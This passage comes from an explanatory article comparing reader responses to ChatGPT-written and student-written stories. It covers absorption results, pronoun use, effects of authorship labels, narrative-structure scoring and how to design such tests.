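| Appreciation (for example, finding the story thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |

Only the difference in absorption was statistically significant, and it was small. A randomly chosen reader of a student's story would be more absorbed than a randomly chosen reader of a ChatGPT story about 56% of the time. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to moderate.

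Appel and colleagues linked the difference to pronouns. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and stories with more personal pronouns were more absorbing. This may be relevant to Labov's model, which began with people talking about themselves. But the researchers didn't test the effect of changing only the pronouns, and a student who writes "I" may also be writing about something that really happened, with better details. The students' stories were also longer, averaging 406 words against ChatGPT's 318, but the analysis found that length didn't explain the difference.

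Several differences between the studies could explain why the two sets of results on absorption conflict. GPT-3.5 wrote much less well than later models. The choice of human writers matters just as much, since stories that students write in 50 minutes for course credit are easier to outdo than stories from an anthology. Appel and colleagues mention an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

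Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story can affect their response more than the actual author does. In two earlier experiments that Appel and colleagues cite, people were less absorbed by a story when it was labeled as AI-written, even though the text was identical. That effect was about twice as large as the difference between the students' stories and ChatGPT's. A tester who wants ratings of the stories themselves should therefore not identify the author, and should ask readers afterwards who they assumed had written them.

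### Why a popular story can still score low

A six-part score rates each story on its own, so it can identify a weak story even when readers prefer that story to another. If a generated story scores 7 out of 20 and the human story it is compared with scores 4, readers may rightly prefer the generated story even though it doesn't make much of a point.

Readers may also like things that the score ignores or penalises. 24 Канал's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026) attributes the preference for ChatGPT's stories in the August study to their simplicity and clear structure. If that is right, readers liked order and ease of reading, which a chronological story can have without a high point. Some may also enjoy a closing moral like the one about paying attention in Lena's story, although it would lower the story's score for evaluation.

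The number of stories each reader sees also matters. Rettberg and Wigers remark that each of their 11,800 stories seems to be about a specific person in a specific situation when read alone, but that this impression disappears when someone reads many of them together. An experiment that gives each person only one story can't show how readers react to repeated elements, such as festivals.

Structure is still related to how much readers like a story. Readers liked GPT-4's stories much better when the model had to plan a setback and a climax. Peterson and McCabe's adult raters also tended to prefer stories with the classic structure, though the ages of the children who told them may partly explain this.

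A direct test would have one group of readers score each story on Labov's parts, and a second group, who had never heard of Labov, rate how much they liked the same story and how absorbed they were. The tester would then need to analyse human and generated stories separately. If models write smoother sentences but give their events less of a point, combining the two kinds of story could make it look as if readers dislike stories with a point, even if they prefer stories with more of a point within each kind.
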